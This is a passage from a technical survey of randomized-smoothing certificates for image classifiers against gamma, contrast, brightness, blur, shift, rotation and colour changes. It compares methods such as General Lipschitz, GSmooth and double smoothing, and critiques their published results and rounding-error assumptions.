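|---|---|---|---|
| 0.100 to 2.68 | 63% | – | – |
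| 0.5 to 1 | at least 63% | 61% | 66% |
| 1 to 2 | at least 63% | 54% | 66% |

The two entries of "at least 63%" follow from the first row, because a picture certified for the wide range is certified for every part of it. The original classifier needed all 1,000 votes to count a picture as certified, while a certificate up to γ = 2 needs only about 960. The re-run still certified fewer pictures.

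Chance is unlikely to explain the gap between 63% and 54%, which is almost three standard errors if both teams used 500 pictures. The number of copies does not seem to explain it either. *General Lipschitz* used 1,000 per picture, and its reported certification times for gamma (1,450 seconds for its own method and 1,470 for Rayleigh smoothing) suggest that both methods ran the network about equally often. Both papers also used a ResNet-50.

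A better formula also cannot explain the 12-point gap between the two methods. The Rayleigh range is already the widest that the vote share p_A allows, so another valid method with the same network, noise and votes could at best match it. *General Lipschitz* also counts votes slightly more strictly, because a copy counts only if the network gives the class a probability above one half. Unless approximation errors inflated the newer method's ranges, the two methods must have differed in the network, its training or the noise.

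The noise is the most suspicious of these. For gamma factors between 0.5 and 1, the comparison lists "Rayleigh(0.1)" as the distribution for both training and smoothing, but a median of 1 requires a scale of 0.849. Taken literally, a scale of 0.1 gives a median factor of 0.118, which turns a mid-grey pixel of 0.5 into 0.92. The certificate would still be valid, since the scale cancels, but f would receive almost only washed-out copies. If the re-run combined a network trained on such copies with Rayleigh noise with a median of 1, its accuracy would suffer. But the notation may mean something else, and the training could also be responsible, since *General Lipschitz* fine-tuned its networks for only two passes through the data.

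The pattern within the re-run at least matches the theory. With Rayleigh noise, certifying γ = 0.5 requires a p_A of 84.1% and certifying γ = 2 requires 93.75%, so the re-run's lower figure should be the one for γ above 1. The 54% result is therefore reasonable evidence that Rayleigh smoothing depends on a well-matched base network, but weak evidence that the newer method certifies more from the same votes.

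### Contrast alone

The same certificates work for contrast, with the contrast factor in place of γ, provided nobody clips the pixel values before the defender's step. Muravev and Petiushko tested only gamma and image scaling, so the contrast results for their method come from *General Lipschitz*.

| Data | *General Lipschitz* | Rayleigh smoothing | *GSmooth* |
|---|---|---|---|
| ImageNet, factors 0.6 to 1.4 | 68% | 68% | – |
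| CIFAR-10 | 86.2% | 86.2% | 85.6% |
| CIFAR-100 | 45.6% | 46.0% | 43.2% |

CIFAR-100 has images of the same size as CIFAR-10 but 100 classes. The two methods perform almost equally on all three datasets, so a general fault in the re-run is less likely to have caused the gap for gamma.

The formulas predict the tie on ImageNet. For factors from 0.6 to 1.4, certification requires a p_A of 77.9% with Rayleigh noise and 78.7% with normal noise of the same spread. The shape of the noise makes little difference over this narrow range, so the tie is weak evidence about which method would do better over a wider one.

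Rayleigh noise may well be the wrong choice over a wide range of contrast. Multiplying all pixels by a small factor shrinks the differences between pictures proportionally and turns everything black, so small contrast factors are damaging, and that is where Rayleigh noise has its long tail. The inverse Rayleigh distribution, which Muravev and Petiushko tried only for gamma, would put the long tail at large factors. Large contrast factors also do harm once f clips the values above 1, so an experiment would be needed to settle which distribution is better.

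## Several changes at once

Separate certificates for contrast and brightness do not guarantee robustness when both change at once. On a plane with contrast along one axis and brightness along the other, the two certificates cover two lines that cross at "no change". An attacker who can adjust both settings can reach a whole rectangle, and the classifier may fail on a picture that is slightly brighter and slightly higher in contrast even if it classifies the picture correctly after either change alone.

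### Contrast with brightness

To certify contrast and brightness together, the defender draws a log-contrast K from a normal distribution with standard deviation σ and a brightness shift B from one with standard deviation τ, and applies e^K(x + B). By the composition rule for this pair, an attack e^k(x + b) moves the centre of the draws from (0, 0) to (k, b) and multiplies the standard deviation of the brightness shift by e^(−k).

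The change of spread is what makes the general theorem hard to use. For brightness alone, the draws that the attack makes rarest all lie on one side of a cut-off. For the pair, the boundary is a parabola, and no closed formula gives the probability of landing on one side of it. (A computer could still find the probability with a one-dimensional numerical integral, so only the formula is missing.)

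Li and colleagues get round this with an intermediate normal distribution, which has the centre of the defender's draws and the spread of the attacked ones. Going from the defender's distribution to the intermediate one changes only the spread. This lowers the leading label's share from p_A to, at worst,

p̃ = 2 − 2Φ(e^k · Φ⁻¹(1 − p_A/2)) if k > 0,

p̃ = 2Φ(e^k · Φ⁻¹((1 + p_A)/2)) − 1 if k ≤ 0.

Raising the contrast brings the brightness draws closer together, so the worst-case classifier makes its mistakes in a narrow band around B = 0. Lowering it spreads the draws out, and the mistakes then fall at values of B far from 0.

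Going from the intermediate distribution to the attacked one only moves the centre, so the ordinary proof for normal noise applies. With p_B = 1 − p_A, the smoothed classifier keeps its answer if

√((k/σ)² + (b·e^k/τ)²) < Φ⁻¹(p̃).

With σ = τ = 0.3, p_A = 0.95, a contrast factor of 1.2 (k = 0.182) and b = 0.1, the change of spread lowers the share from 0.95 to 0.940, which gives a limit of 1.55. The left side is √(0.61² + 0.40²) = 0.73, well below the limit, so the certificate covers this change.

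Lowering the contrast weakens the certificate more. A factor of 1/1.2 reduces the share to 0.898 and the limit to 1.27. Wrong answers at extreme brightness can be rare in the original vote but become much more common once the draws spread out.

An attacker can choose any point (k, b) in a rectangle, and there are too many to check individually. Li and colleagues therefore replace e^k in the condition by 1 whenever k is negative, which makes the condition slightly stricter. The left side then grows with the size of k and of b, while the right side shrinks as k moves away from 0, so checking the two corners (k₀, b₀) and (−k₀, b₀) is enough. In the example, the left sides at these corners are 0.73 and 0.69, below the right sides of 1.55 and 1.27, so the certificate covers all contrast factors from 0.83 to 1.2 combined with all brightness shifts within ±0.1.

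The two-step condition is stricter than necessary because each step assumes a different worst-case classifier, and no single network can be both. The first step's classifier fails in a band of brightness or at both extremes, and the second's fails on one side of a straight line. For a pure contrast change with σ = τ = 0.3 and p_A = 0.95, the condition covers factors from 0.73 to 1.53. Randomising only the contrast would cover factors from 0.61 to 1.64 at the same p_A. Part of that difference is unavoidable, because the contrast change also alters the spread of the brightness draws.

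### Reading the published ranges

The experiments write the change as (1 + c)x + b, with the contrast applied first. Since this equals e^k(x + e^(−k)·b) with e^k = 1 + c, the conversion multiplies b by e^(−k), which cancels the factor e^k in the condition:

√((ln(1 + c)/σ)² + (b/τ)²) < Φ⁻¹(p̃).

For c = 0.2 and b = 0.1, the left side is 0.69 instead of 0.73. The two-corner check is at least as strict as this condition, so certificates that pass it hold for either order of operations.

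The contrast range is less clear. Li and colleagues tested contrast changes of ±40% on ImageNet, with noise on both parameters. That means factors from 0.6 to 1.4, but the corner check covers log-contrasts from −k₀ to k₀. A range symmetric in log-contrast that includes 0.6 must extend to 1.67, and one that stops at 1.4 reaches down only to 0.71. The lower end matters a lot because it sets the vote share p_A that a certificate needs. The table adds the p_A that the two-step condition requires if the range reaches 0.6.

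| σ = τ | p_A needed for a factor of 0.6 | Clean accuracy | Certified accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | 99.92% | 72.8% | 58.4% |
| 0.4 | 99.38% | 71.4% | 63.6% |
| 0.5 | 98.3% | 68.6% | 65.0% |

With several changes at once, certified accuracy still rises when the noise grows from 0.4 to 0.5, whereas it fell for brightness alone. It rises because the extra noise relaxes a very demanding requirement.

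When the attacker could change both contrast and brightness by ±40%, Li and colleagues certified 82.4% of pictures on CIFAR-10 and 61.4% on ImageNet, compared with 87.0% and 70.0% for brightness alone. Under adaptive attacks that changed both, the smoothed classifiers were still correct on 85.8% and 68.4% of pictures. On ImageNet, this leaves 35 test pictures that withstood every attack but are not certified, compared with two for brightness alone. A stronger attack might break some of them, but the gap is probably also partly due to the strict two-step condition.

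### Adding blur, shifts and rotation

Gaussian blur, sideways or vertical shifts, contrast and brightness together still form a resolvable transformation. The defender draws the squared blur radius from an exponential distribution with mean 1/λ and the other parameters from normal distributions. Let D be the combined size of the three normal changes, calculated as before but with the squared shift distance, in standard deviations, added under the root. An attack that also blurs with squared radius a leaves the answer unchanged if

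1 − p̃ < e^(−λa) · (1 − Φ(D)).

The left side is the share of wrong answers, which can be at most 15.9% when D = 1 and there is no blur. A blur as strong as the defender's average divides this limit by e, reducing it to 5.8%.

The certified accuracies given earlier for this combination, 32.8% on ImageNet and 58.2% on CIFAR-10, are for different ranges of change. On ImageNet, the attacker could use a squared blur radius of up to 10, shifts of up to 10 pixels and changes of ±20% in contrast and brightness. Under attack, the smoothed classifier was 47.4% accurate and an ordinary network 4.0%. On CIFAR-10, the limits were a squared radius of 1, shifts of 5 pixels and changes of ±10%. Li and colleagues combine no more than two changes in most of their tests, because combining more tends to produce unrealistic pictures that even people find hard to recognise.

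Rotation has no exact composition rule, so it needs another approach. Li and colleagues rotate the picture to many closely spaced angles, add pixel noise at each one, and check that the certified ℓ2 radius R is larger than M, the greatest distance from any rotated picture to the nearest one they tested. To include brightness changes of up to b₀, they add a random brightness shift with standard deviation σ_b to the pixel noise and require

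R > √(M² + (σ·b₀/σ_b)²).

Adding brightness changes to rotations lowers certified accuracy slightly. On CIFAR-10, with rotations of up to 10 degrees, it falls from 70.6% to 70.2% when the attacker may also change the brightness by ±10%. On ImageNet, with rotations of up to 30 degrees and brightness changes of ±20%, it falls from 30.4% to 26.8%.

### Following the score along a path

The approach of Li and colleagues needs a new derivation for each new combination of changes. *General Lipschitz* replaces the derivation with a numerical procedure that works for any resolvable combination. The procedure bounds how fast the vote can change as the attacker moves gradually from no change to the chosen setting.

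In one example, brightness has σ = 0.3 and 10% of the votes are wrong. If the attacker brightens the picture slightly, some draws become a little more likely and others a little less. The rate of this change for a single draw is the gradient of its log-probability. In the worst case, the base classifier's wrong answers all fall on the draws with the highest gradients, so the procedure samples many draws, sorts them by gradient and adds up the top tenth. This gives a maximum growth rate of 0.585 for the wrong share, so a shift of 0.01 can raise it from 10% to about 10.6%. The maximum rate rises with the wrong share and reaches 1.33 when half the votes are wrong.

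In the last step, dividing each small rise in the wrong share by the maximum rate gives the smallest shift that could cause it. Integrating these shifts as the wrong share rises from 10% to 50% gives 0.384, the same limit as in the basic brightness proof.

With several parameters, the maximum rate also depends on where the attacker is along the path. *General Lipschitz* therefore bounds it by a product p(h)·g(β), where h is the vote share and β the parameter setting, and integrates the two factors separately:

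ξ(h) = ∫ dh/p(h), ĝ(β) = the integral of g along the straight path to β.

The certificate holds for every point on the path if ĝ(β) < ξ(½) − ξ(1 − h), where h is now the share of the correct label. Neither ĝ nor ξ depends on the image, so the defender can compute both once and reuse them. For contrast with brightness on ImageNet, computing them took 170 seconds, and certifying images then took 1,350 seconds.

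A single check covers only a line and can't cover a whole rectangle, so the tests check a grid of end points. Increasing the grid from 11 to 101 points per axis made almost no difference. The lines between neighbouring end points remain unchecked, but ĝ changes smoothly enough that this is a minor concern.

For contrast with brightness, the method can do better than the two-step condition because it follows the change in centre and the change in spread together. These are its results for combinations on ImageNet, with 1,000 copies per picture:

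| Changes | Ranges | *General Lipschitz* | Method of Li and colleagues, re-run |
|---|---|---|---|
| Contrast, brightness | factor 0.6–1.4, ±0.4 | 62% | 59% |
| Gamma, contrast | 0.8–1.4, factor 0.6–2.0 | 62% | – |
| Brightness, shift | ±0.2, ±56 pixels | 46% | 2% |
| Contrast, shift | factor 0.8–1.2, ±25 pixels | 9% | – |
| Contrast, brightness, shift | factor 0.8–1.2, ±0.2, ±15 pixels | 6% | – |
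| Shift, blur, brightness, contrast | ±3 pixels, radius parameter 1–3, ±0.1, factor 0.95–1.05 | 20% | – |

The three-point lead in the first row is 15 pictures out of 500, which would be weak evidence on its own. The method also leads on CIFAR-10, with 85.5% against 83.4%, and on CIFAR-100, with 41.6% against 38.0%. Since theory predicts an advantage here, it is probably real, though small. Li and colleagues reported 61.4% for the same nominal range in their own tests, with 100,000 copies per picture.

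Li and colleagues did not test gamma combined with contrast, but their formulas would cover it. Taking the logarithm of c·x^γ gives ln c + γ·ln x, so gamma acts on the logarithms of the pixel values as a contrast factor, and contrast acts as a brightness shift. A defender who draws ln γ and ln c from normal distributions could use the two-step condition with only the order of the two operations changed.

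The combinations of contrast with shifts fail badly. *General Lipschitz* attributes this to over-smoothing, meaning that the random changes damage the copies so much that the correct label often gets less than half of the vote. The arithmetic supports this, because with the listed noise the far corner of the range for contrast and shifts is only about 1.3 standard deviations from "no change", so a vote share of roughly 90% would be enough to certify it. The networks evidently fell far short of that. It is unclear why, because the problem did not appear when contrast noise of 0.6 was combined with brightness noise of 0.6, or when shifts with a standard deviation of 30 pixels were combined with brightness noise of 0.4. The networks had only two passes of fine-tuning, which may not have been enough for contrast and shifts together.

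### Whether the numerical certificate is a proof

The theorem behind *General Lipschitz* assumes that the true functions ξ and ĝ are known. The program instead estimates them from a finite number of samples on a grid of parameters, and α does not cover the estimation error.

The appendix does not settle how large the estimation error could be. It first applies the Dvoretzky–Kiefer–Wolfowitz inequality, which limits how far a sample's distribution can stray from the true one. Keeping the error below 0.01 with 99.9% confidence takes about 38,000 draws, and keeping it below 0.001 takes 3.8 million. The appendix describes these guarantees as rather loose and notes that they do not cover the inverse of the distribution, which the sorting step needs. It then derives an approximate error that shrinks with the square root of the number of draws, but this holds only for large samples and depends on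 quantities that must also be estimated. The algorithms do not add a safety margin for either error.

Plots in the appendix suggest that the errors are small. For contrast with brightness, the curves hardly change once the number of draws is large, and a coarser grid makes ĝ larger, which is conservative. But a coarser grid also raises ξ, and the appendix says only that this matters less in the difference used in the certificate.

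The row for brightness with shifts gives a stronger reason for caution. Both changes are additive, and for additive changes with normal noise the formula of Li and colleagues is already exact. No valid method can certify more pictures from the same votes, yet the table has 46% against 2%. The listed noise has a standard deviation of 0.4 for brightness and 30 pixels in each direction for shifts, so the far corner of the range lies

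√(2·(56/30)² + (0.2/0.4)²) = 2.69

standard deviations from "no change". A unanimous vote of 1,000 copies supports at most 2.46. Taken literally, these settings would not allow a valid certificate for a single picture. The range may instead be a circle of radius 56, which would bring the distance down to 1.93, but the two methods should then have tied, unless they used different networks or votes. The 46% needs an explanation before anyone relies on it.

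The method could be made rigorous with moderate extra computation. Because the two functions do not depend on the image, a defender could estimate them once from millions of draws, reserve part of α for the estimation errors, and use conservative bounds in place of the estimates. Until this is done, the method's results for combinations are good approximations of certificates. This caveat does not apply to brightness alone, because the functions then have exact formulas.

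### Changes with no composition rule

Both methods need a rule for the combined effect of two successive changes. Some changes, such as zoom blur, defocus blur and pixelation (which turns a picture into coarse blocks), have no such rule. *GSmooth* trains a neural network to imitate the change, using a network structure that makes a proof possible.

This surrogate network has the form H(F₁(θ) + F₂(x)), where F₁ encodes the parameter θ, F₂ encodes the picture x, and H turns the sum of the two codes into the changed picture. Inside the network, the parameter therefore acts by addition, much like a brightness shift. But the attacker's picture has already passed through the whole change once before the defender encodes it, so its code may have moved in a way that no change in the defender's θ could reproduce.

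Extra noise takes care of the mismatch. Besides drawing θ with standard deviation σ₁, the defender adds normal noise with standard deviation σ₂ to every number in the code. If F₁ is linear with matrix A₁, the certified range of the parameter is

R = (Φ⁻¹(p_A) − Φ⁻¹(p_B)) / (2M*),

where M* is the largest value of √(1/σ₁² + m²/σ₂²) over all allowed parameters. The mismatch m is the difference between the rate at which the attacker's parameter moves the picture's code and the rate A₁ at which the defender's parameter does. If m is zero, R is the same as in the brightness certificate. With σ₁ = 0.5, σ₂ = 0.1 and a mismatch of 0.3, M* rises from 2 to 3.6 and the range shrinks by 45%.

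More noise in the code reduces the effect of the mismatch but also makes the images harder to recognise. In a test with rotational blur on CIFAR-10 and σ₁ = 0.5, certified accuracy rose from 46.5% to 48.4% when σ₂ increased from 0.05 to 0.10, then fell to 18.3% at σ₂ = 0.25.

So far, the certificate covers only the surrogate's imitation of the change. *GSmooth* extends it to the real change by proving that if every picture the surrogate produces lies within an ℓ2 distance ε of the real one, the real range is larger than R·(1 − Aε). The constant A depends on how sensitive the surrogate's layers are to their inputs, not on the classifier. If Aε were 0.05, a range of 0.40 would shrink to 0.38. If Aε were 1 or more, the bound would not guarantee any range.

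The proof therefore holds only if the values of ε and M* are valid for every parameter the attacker may choose. ε is the error of a trained network, which would normally be measured on examples. The largest error found this way is not an upper bound, because untested examples may give a larger one. *GSmooth* includes the correction for ε in its results and describes its effect as negligible in practice.

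For the harder changes, *GSmooth* certified pictures when none of the methods it was compared with could. On CIFAR-10 it certified 44.6% for zoom blur, 45.3% for pixelation and 25.0% for defocus blur. For contrast with brightness it certified 82.5%, practically the same as Li and colleagues' 82.4%, so the surrogate doesn't help when a formula is available. In the later ImageNet comparison it tied with *General Lipschitz* at 62%, although *General Lipschitz* describes it as not scalable to large datasets.

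### Hue and saturation

Colour changes fit the same theory if suitably defined. The HSV colour model describes a pixel by its hue (an angle on the colour wheel), its saturation and its value (the largest of its three colour numbers). Turning the hue by 20 degrees and then by 30 is the same as turning it by 50, so hue changes are additive, except that hue wraps around at 360 degrees. Turning the hue also never causes clipping, because it leaves a pixel's largest and smallest colour numbers unchanged.

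Hue lies on a circle, which allows an unusually strong certificate. If the defender draws the hue shift uniformly from all 360 degrees, an attack on the hue does not change the distribution of the copies, so any lead in the vote certifies every possible hue shift. However, f then has to classify images without using hue, which is acceptable for telling a car from a horse but not for telling a ripe tomato from an unripe one.

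Many image programs define saturation as a blend between a pixel and its own grey level L, so that each colour value x becomes L + s·(x − L). The blend leaves L unchanged, so applying two factors in a row is the same as applying their product, as with contrast. Large factors can push values outside the range 0 to 1, where they are clipped. For example, doubling the saturation of a pixel with red, green and blue values of 0.8, 0.4 and 0.2 gives 1.10, 0.30 and −0.10 before clipping.

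This kind of saturation change does not combine with hue shifts into a single change of the same form, because rotating the hue changes the grey level. For example, halving the saturation of pure red (1, 0, 0), rotating the hue by 120 degrees, multiplying the saturation by 1.4 and rotating the hue back gives (0.73, 0.03, 0.03). A single saturation factor of 0.7 gives (0.79, 0.09, 0.09), and no other single change of this form gives the first result either. If the defender instead multiplies the saturation coordinate of HSV, the two changes act on separate coordinates and the pair is resolvable, as long as nothing clips.

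Kumar, Levine and colleagues (2022) bound the average accuracy over a collection of pictures, rather than certifying each picture, in *Certifying Model Accuracy under Distribution Shifts*. Their bound applies when the average size of the change is limited, and they use it for changes in hue, saturation and brightness. The classifier labels one randomly changed copy of each picture. Moving the centre of normal noise with standard deviation σ by d can change the probability of a correct answer by at most 2Φ(d/(2σ)) − 1. Because this bound rises more and more slowly as d grows, the average loss over the collection is at most the bound at the average d. With σ = 0.3 and an average brightness shift of 0.1, accuracy falls by at most 13.2 percentage points. The guarantee holds even if someone leaves nine pictures in ten unchanged and shifts the tenth by 1.0, but it does not identify which pictures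 keep their labels.

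## Images stored in 8 bits: paying for the rounding error

The gamma certificates described so far assume that the attacked image reaches the defender unrounded. For an image saved in 8 bits, the proof requires a bound on the ℓ2 norm of the conversion error ε(β, γ, x), which is the difference between the image produced by applying the attacker's γ and then the defender's β, and the image produced by a single gamma correction of βγ.

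### How half a level grows

Suppose the attacker darkens a picture with γ = 1.33 and saves it, and the defender then draws β = 0.5. The table shows four pixel values at each step. All numbers are in levels from 0 to 255, and the defender's program does not round its own result.

| Original level | After the attack, exact | Stored as | After β = 0.5 | Single correction | Error |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
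| 2 | 0.40 | 0 | 0 | 10.1 | 10.1 |
| 5 | 1.37 | 1 | 16.0 | 18.7 | 2.7 |
| 50 | 29.2 | 29 | 86.0 | 86.3 | 0.3 |
| 200 | 184.6 | 185 | 217.2 | 217.0 | 0.2 |

Rounding moves a value by at most half a level. The defender's correction multiplies that error by roughly β·y^(β−1), where y is the stored value on a scale from 0 to 1. For β = 0.5, this factor is 8 at level 1 and 0.5 at white. This is why a rounding error of 0.37 levels at level 5 grows to 2.7 levels.

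The error is larger for values that turn completely black. In the example, level 2 ends up at 0 whatever β the defender draws, while a single correction would have raised it to level 134 for β = 0.1. Rayleigh noise with a median of 1 produces a β below 0.1 in 0.7% of draws. No useful limit on the conversion error therefore holds for every draw, so the defender has to use one that holds for most draws.

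Even if rounding errors do not grow, they add up over the whole image. An error of half a level in every value gives an ℓ2 distance of √3,072/510 = 0.109 for a 32 by 32 colour image and 0.76 for a 224 by 224 one. If the errors are spread evenly between minus and plus half a level, the distances are 0.063 and 0.44. A certified ℓ2 radius does not grow with resolution, so rounding uses up about seven times as much of it on the larger image.

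Adding another rounding step before the network would not remove the error. Voráček and Hein considered such a step for floating-point errors, which are so small that they change a rounded value only if the original value lies almost exactly halfway between two levels. They estimate a 0.997 probability that no rounded value in an image changes on CIFAR-10, and 0.86 on ImageNet. A conversion error of several levels would remain after rounding. Voráček and Hein also suggest treating rounding error as the budget of an attacker who alters pixels, and this idea does apply to stored images.

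### A vote inside a vote

Fischer, Baader and Vechev, in *Certified Defense to Image Transformations via Randomized Smoothing*, smooth the network twice. They developed the method for rotations and shifts, where interpolation and 8-bit rounding together cause the mismatch. Muravev and Petiushko use it for gamma correction, where it works like this:

1. Choose a bound E on the ℓ2 size of the conversion error.
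2. Draw a gamma factor β and apply it to the picture.
3. Add normal pixel noise to this copy many times, run the network on each noisy version and take a vote.
4. Accept the winning label only if the certificate against pixel noise has a radius of at least E. Otherwise, count the copy as misclassified.
5. Repeat steps 2 to 4 for many gamma factors, and compute the gamma certificate from the accepted labels.

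Suppose the inner vote over pixel noise returns "frog" for the exactly corrected copy G_(βγ)(x), with a certified radius of E. The copy that the defender gets from the attacked picture, G_β(G_γ(x)), lies within E of it, so the inner vote returns "frog" there too. The gamma proof uses only these labels, so the difference in pixels does not affect it. The drawback is computing time, since 40 gamma factors with 50 noisy versions each take 2,000 runs of the network.

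The inner step can go wrong in three ways. The noisy versions may be an unlucky sample (probability α), the conversion error may exceed E (probability 1 − q_E), or the estimate of q_E may itself be too optimistic (probability α_E). Muravev and Petiushko add the three:

ρ = α + (1 − q_E) + α_E = 0.001 + 0.1 + 0.01 = 0.111.

They subtract this failure budget from p_A and add it to p_B before computing the certified gamma range.

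### Bounding the error by guess, by sample or for one picture

What the certificate promises depends on how the defender obtains E, and Fischer and colleagues offer three versions.

The heuristic version ignores the conversion error and smooths only over the transformation parameter. It gives no guarantee for stored pictures, but with rotations of up to 30 degrees, it raised accuracy on attacked CIFAR-10 pictures from 26% to 85% without retraining the network. However, the original and smoothed classifiers were tested on the same attacked pictures, so the attack was not tailored to the smoothed one.

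For the distributional version, the defender measures errors on training pictures and picks an E that covers nearly all of them. On 1,000 CIFAR-10 pictures, the largest error from rotation was 0.51, and Fischer and colleagues chose E = 0.77. With pixel noise of σ = 0.25, a radius of 0.77 requires 99.9% agreement in the inner vote. Establishing that level of agreement takes about 6,000 noisy versions, all classified the same way. Fischer and colleagues used 10,000 noisy versions for each of 200 rotations, or two million runs of the network per picture.

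In the individual version, the defender computes E for each picture while classifying it. This gives the strongest guarantee, but the defender normally has only the altered picture and so must allow for every original that could have produced it.

Contrast changes do not need this estimation. If each value in the attacker's saved picture is off by at most half a level and the defender multiplies the picture by c, the error per value is at most c times half a level for any picture. With σ = 0.3 on the log-contrast, 99.9% of the factors are below 2.53, so E = 0.27 is enough for any 32 by 32 colour image that the attack does not clip. If the inner vote uses noise with σ = 0.25, the winning class then needs an 86% share. Gamma correction has no such simple limit because its slope is steep near black.

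### What remains of the gamma results

On CIFAR-10, Muravev and Petiushko estimated E = 0.18 for attacks with γ between 0.86 and 1.15, and E = 0.22 for γ between 0.71 and 1.33, both with q_E = 0.9. They smoothed a ResNet-20 first with pixel noise of σ = 0.25 and then over gamma with Rayleigh noise. The last two columns of the table give the votes a picture needs according to the formulas, if α applies to both votes.

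| Gamma range | Gamma factors × noisy versions | α | Certified accuracy | Gamma copies that must pass | Noisy versions that must agree |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.154–2.44, exact values | 1,000, no pixel noise | 0.001 | 81% | 995 of 1,000 | – |
| 0.71–1.33, stored | 40 × 50 | 0.001 | 13% | 40 of 40 | 49 of 50 |
| 0.71–1.33, stored | 40 × 50 | 0.01 | 20% | 39 of 40 | 47 of 50 |
| 0.86–1.15, stored | 20 × 50 | 0.001 | 18% | 20 of 20 | 48 of 50 |
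| 0.86–1.15, stored | 40 × 50 | 0.01 | 33% | 36 of 40 | 46 of 50 |

Certified accuracy falls from 81% to between 13% and 33%, although the ranges are far narrower. (The row with 20 gamma factors is slightly inconsistent. After subtracting ρ, even 20 unanimous votes cover only 0.863 to 1.145, so the 18% must come from marginally different settings or from rounding the ends of the range.)

Later work has not improved on these figures. *General Lipschitz* also starts its derivation with pixel noise, but only to make a probability density well defined, and then lets the noise shrink to zero. The 66% it reports for gamma factors between 1 and 2 on ImageNet therefore applies to the idealised setting.

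### Why so few pictures pass

Muravev and Petiushko name two causes. They could afford fewer gamma factors, and the network now has to withstand pixel noise as well.

The smaller number of gamma factors and the failure budget ρ both narrow the widest range that can be certified for an image. Forty unanimous votes certify factors from 0.50 to 1.63, compared with 0.10 to 2.68 for a thousand. Subtracting ρ from the lower bound of 0.841 for forty votes leaves 0.730, which narrows the range to 0.67 to 1.38. This just covers the attack range of 0.71 to 1.33, but it would not if a single gamma copy failed.

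Still, the need for 40 correct votes out of 40 does not fully explain the 13% result. In the idealised test, 81% of pictures received at least 995 correct votes out of 1,000. A picture with a true vote share of 99.5% gets 40 correct votes in a row with probability 0.995^40, or 82%. If the network had stayed that reliable, roughly two thirds of the test pictures would have passed.

Most of the loss must therefore come from the inner vote, where at least 49 of the 50 noisy versions have to agree for each of the 40 gamma factors. Even a good network can fail this test. If it labels each noisy version correctly with probability 99%, independently of the others, a group of 50 passes with probability 91%, and all 40 groups pass with probability 2%. At 99.9% per version, all 40 pass with probability 95%.

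With unlimited noisy versions, however, the inner vote would need only 81%, so much of the drop could be due to the small computing budget. Raising α from 0.001 to 0.01 with the same network increased certified accuracy from 13% to 20%, which also suggests that the budget matters. Li and colleagues used 100,000 copies per picture for brightness. Splitting that number into 200 gamma factors with 500 noisy versions each would lower the requirements to about 90% of the gamma copies and 87% of the noisy versions. It is unclear how many more pictures would pass, since pixel noise also makes the network less accurate, and Muravev and Petiushko did not report results with a larger budget.

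More computation is not enough for every transformation. They also tried shrinking images and enlarging them again, which loses detail, and found that the average error on CIFAR-10 was too large for pixel noise to absorb at a satisfactory accuracy.

### A 90% bound and a single picture

A separate problem is that Muravev and Petiushko apply an average failure rate to each picture. They define q_E = 0.9 as the probability, over a random picture and a random β together, that the conversion error stays within E for every γ in the attack range. They then subtract the remaining 10% from each picture's vote share. But the failure rate could be 100% on a tenth of the pictures and zero on the rest.

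For gamma, failures do concentrate in dark pictures. Take a 32 by 32 colour image in which 100 of the 3,072 values are at level 2. An attack with γ = 1.33 turns these values black. For any β below 0.59, a single correction would have raised each of them to at least 0.022, so their combined error is at least 0.22. Errors this large occur in about 21% of draws. With 40 unanimous votes and α = 0.001, a certificate for this attack range allows a failure rate of at most 12%, so the proof does not apply to this picture. The label may still be stable, but the published procedure cannot detect that the proof does not apply.

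Fischer and colleagues avoid the problem by nesting the two probabilities. Their bound requires the error to stay within E in at least 99.9% of draws for at least 99% of pictures. For any picture in that 99%, subtracting 0.1% for the conversion error is then correct. We don't know which pictures are in the other 1%, so the guarantee is a statement about a randomly chosen picture.

A defender who has the original picture can check whether its conversion error stays within E by drawing many values of β and computing the largest error for each, without running the network. If 688 draws all stay within E, the picture's failure rate is below 1% with 99.9% confidence. Pictures that fail the check would need a larger E or go without a certificate.

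In *Should We Pay This Much for Robustness?*, Zargarbashi, Akhondzadeh and Bojchevski (2026) accept a guarantee that holds only on average in exchange for speed. They replace the usual vote with a test that needs fewer runs of the network. They calibrate it on unlabelled pictures so that, for at most a chosen share of future inputs, an attack changes the label and the test still approves the input. They state that this guarantee does not hold for any particular input or class. With the limit set at 5%, the test approved 56.1% of ImageNet pictures at an ℓ2 radius of 0.14, using 51 runs per picture, while ordinary smoothing approved 70.1% with 2,000. A radius of 0.14 would cover worst-case rounding on a CIFAR-10 picture but not on an ImageNet picture, where rounding can reach 0.76.

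### Covering the range with a grid

Double smoothing keeps the composition rule and accounts for small violations of it. For rotation and scaling, Li and colleagues drop the rule and use the grid of closely spaced settings described earlier. The classifier, smoothed only with pixel noise, must give the same label at every grid point, with a certified radius large enough to cover the images between grid points.

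Li and colleagues compared the two approaches on rotation, and the grid did much better. On CIFAR-10, they certified 70.6% of pictures with the grid for rotations of up to 10 degrees and 63.6% for up to 30 degrees, against 37% and 22% with the distributional version of double smoothing. They did not test gamma, but it should be easier than rotation because the distance between neighbouring pictures has a simple upper bound.

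A pixel value x changes with γ at the rate

|d(x^γ)/dγ| = x^γ · ln(1/x) ≤ 1/(e·γ).

The maximum occurs at x = e^(−1/γ), a fairly dark grey. Black and white do not move at all. For γ from 0.86 to 1.15, 35 evenly spaced factors are 0.0085 apart, so no factor is more than 0.0043 from the nearest grid point. On a 32 by 32 colour image this gives a gap of at most

M = √3,072 · 0.0043 / (e · 0.86) ≈ 0.10.

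The attacker also saves the image in 8 bits, and the rounding moves it by up to another 0.109. The certified radius must therefore exceed 0.21 at every grid point. With σ = 0.25, this requires p_A above Φ(0.21/0.25), or about 0.80.

For α = 0.001, 31 noisy versions per grid point are enough to establish that share if the network gives them all the same label, so certifying a picture takes at least 1,085 runs of the network. With 100 versions per grid point (3,500 runs), the network may get up to eight of each hundred wrong. This is a much looser requirement than the 49 out of 50 in the double-smoothing experiment, and there is no failure allowance to subtract.

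The defender can use the full α at each of the 35 grid points instead of dividing it among them. A false certificate requires every point to pass, including at least one whose true vote share is too low, and that point passes with probability at most α.

The gap of 0.10 is also pessimistic, because it is calculated as if every value in the picture were the grey that moves fastest. The defender can compute the real gap instead. Each pixel value moves in only one direction as γ increases, so within half a grid step of a grid point, the distance from that point is largest at the midpoint between it and its neighbour. The defender therefore only needs to measure distances at these midpoints. This shortcut does not work for rotation. For CIFAR-10 pictures, Li and colleagues used 556 grid angles, measured distances at 200 closely spaced angles between each pair of neighbours, and added a separate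 bound to cover the angles between those measurements.

The grid also reduces the computation the deployed classifier needs. With double smoothing, the defender has to run both votes on every incoming picture. The grid is used only for certification, so classifying a picture takes a single vote over pixel noise.

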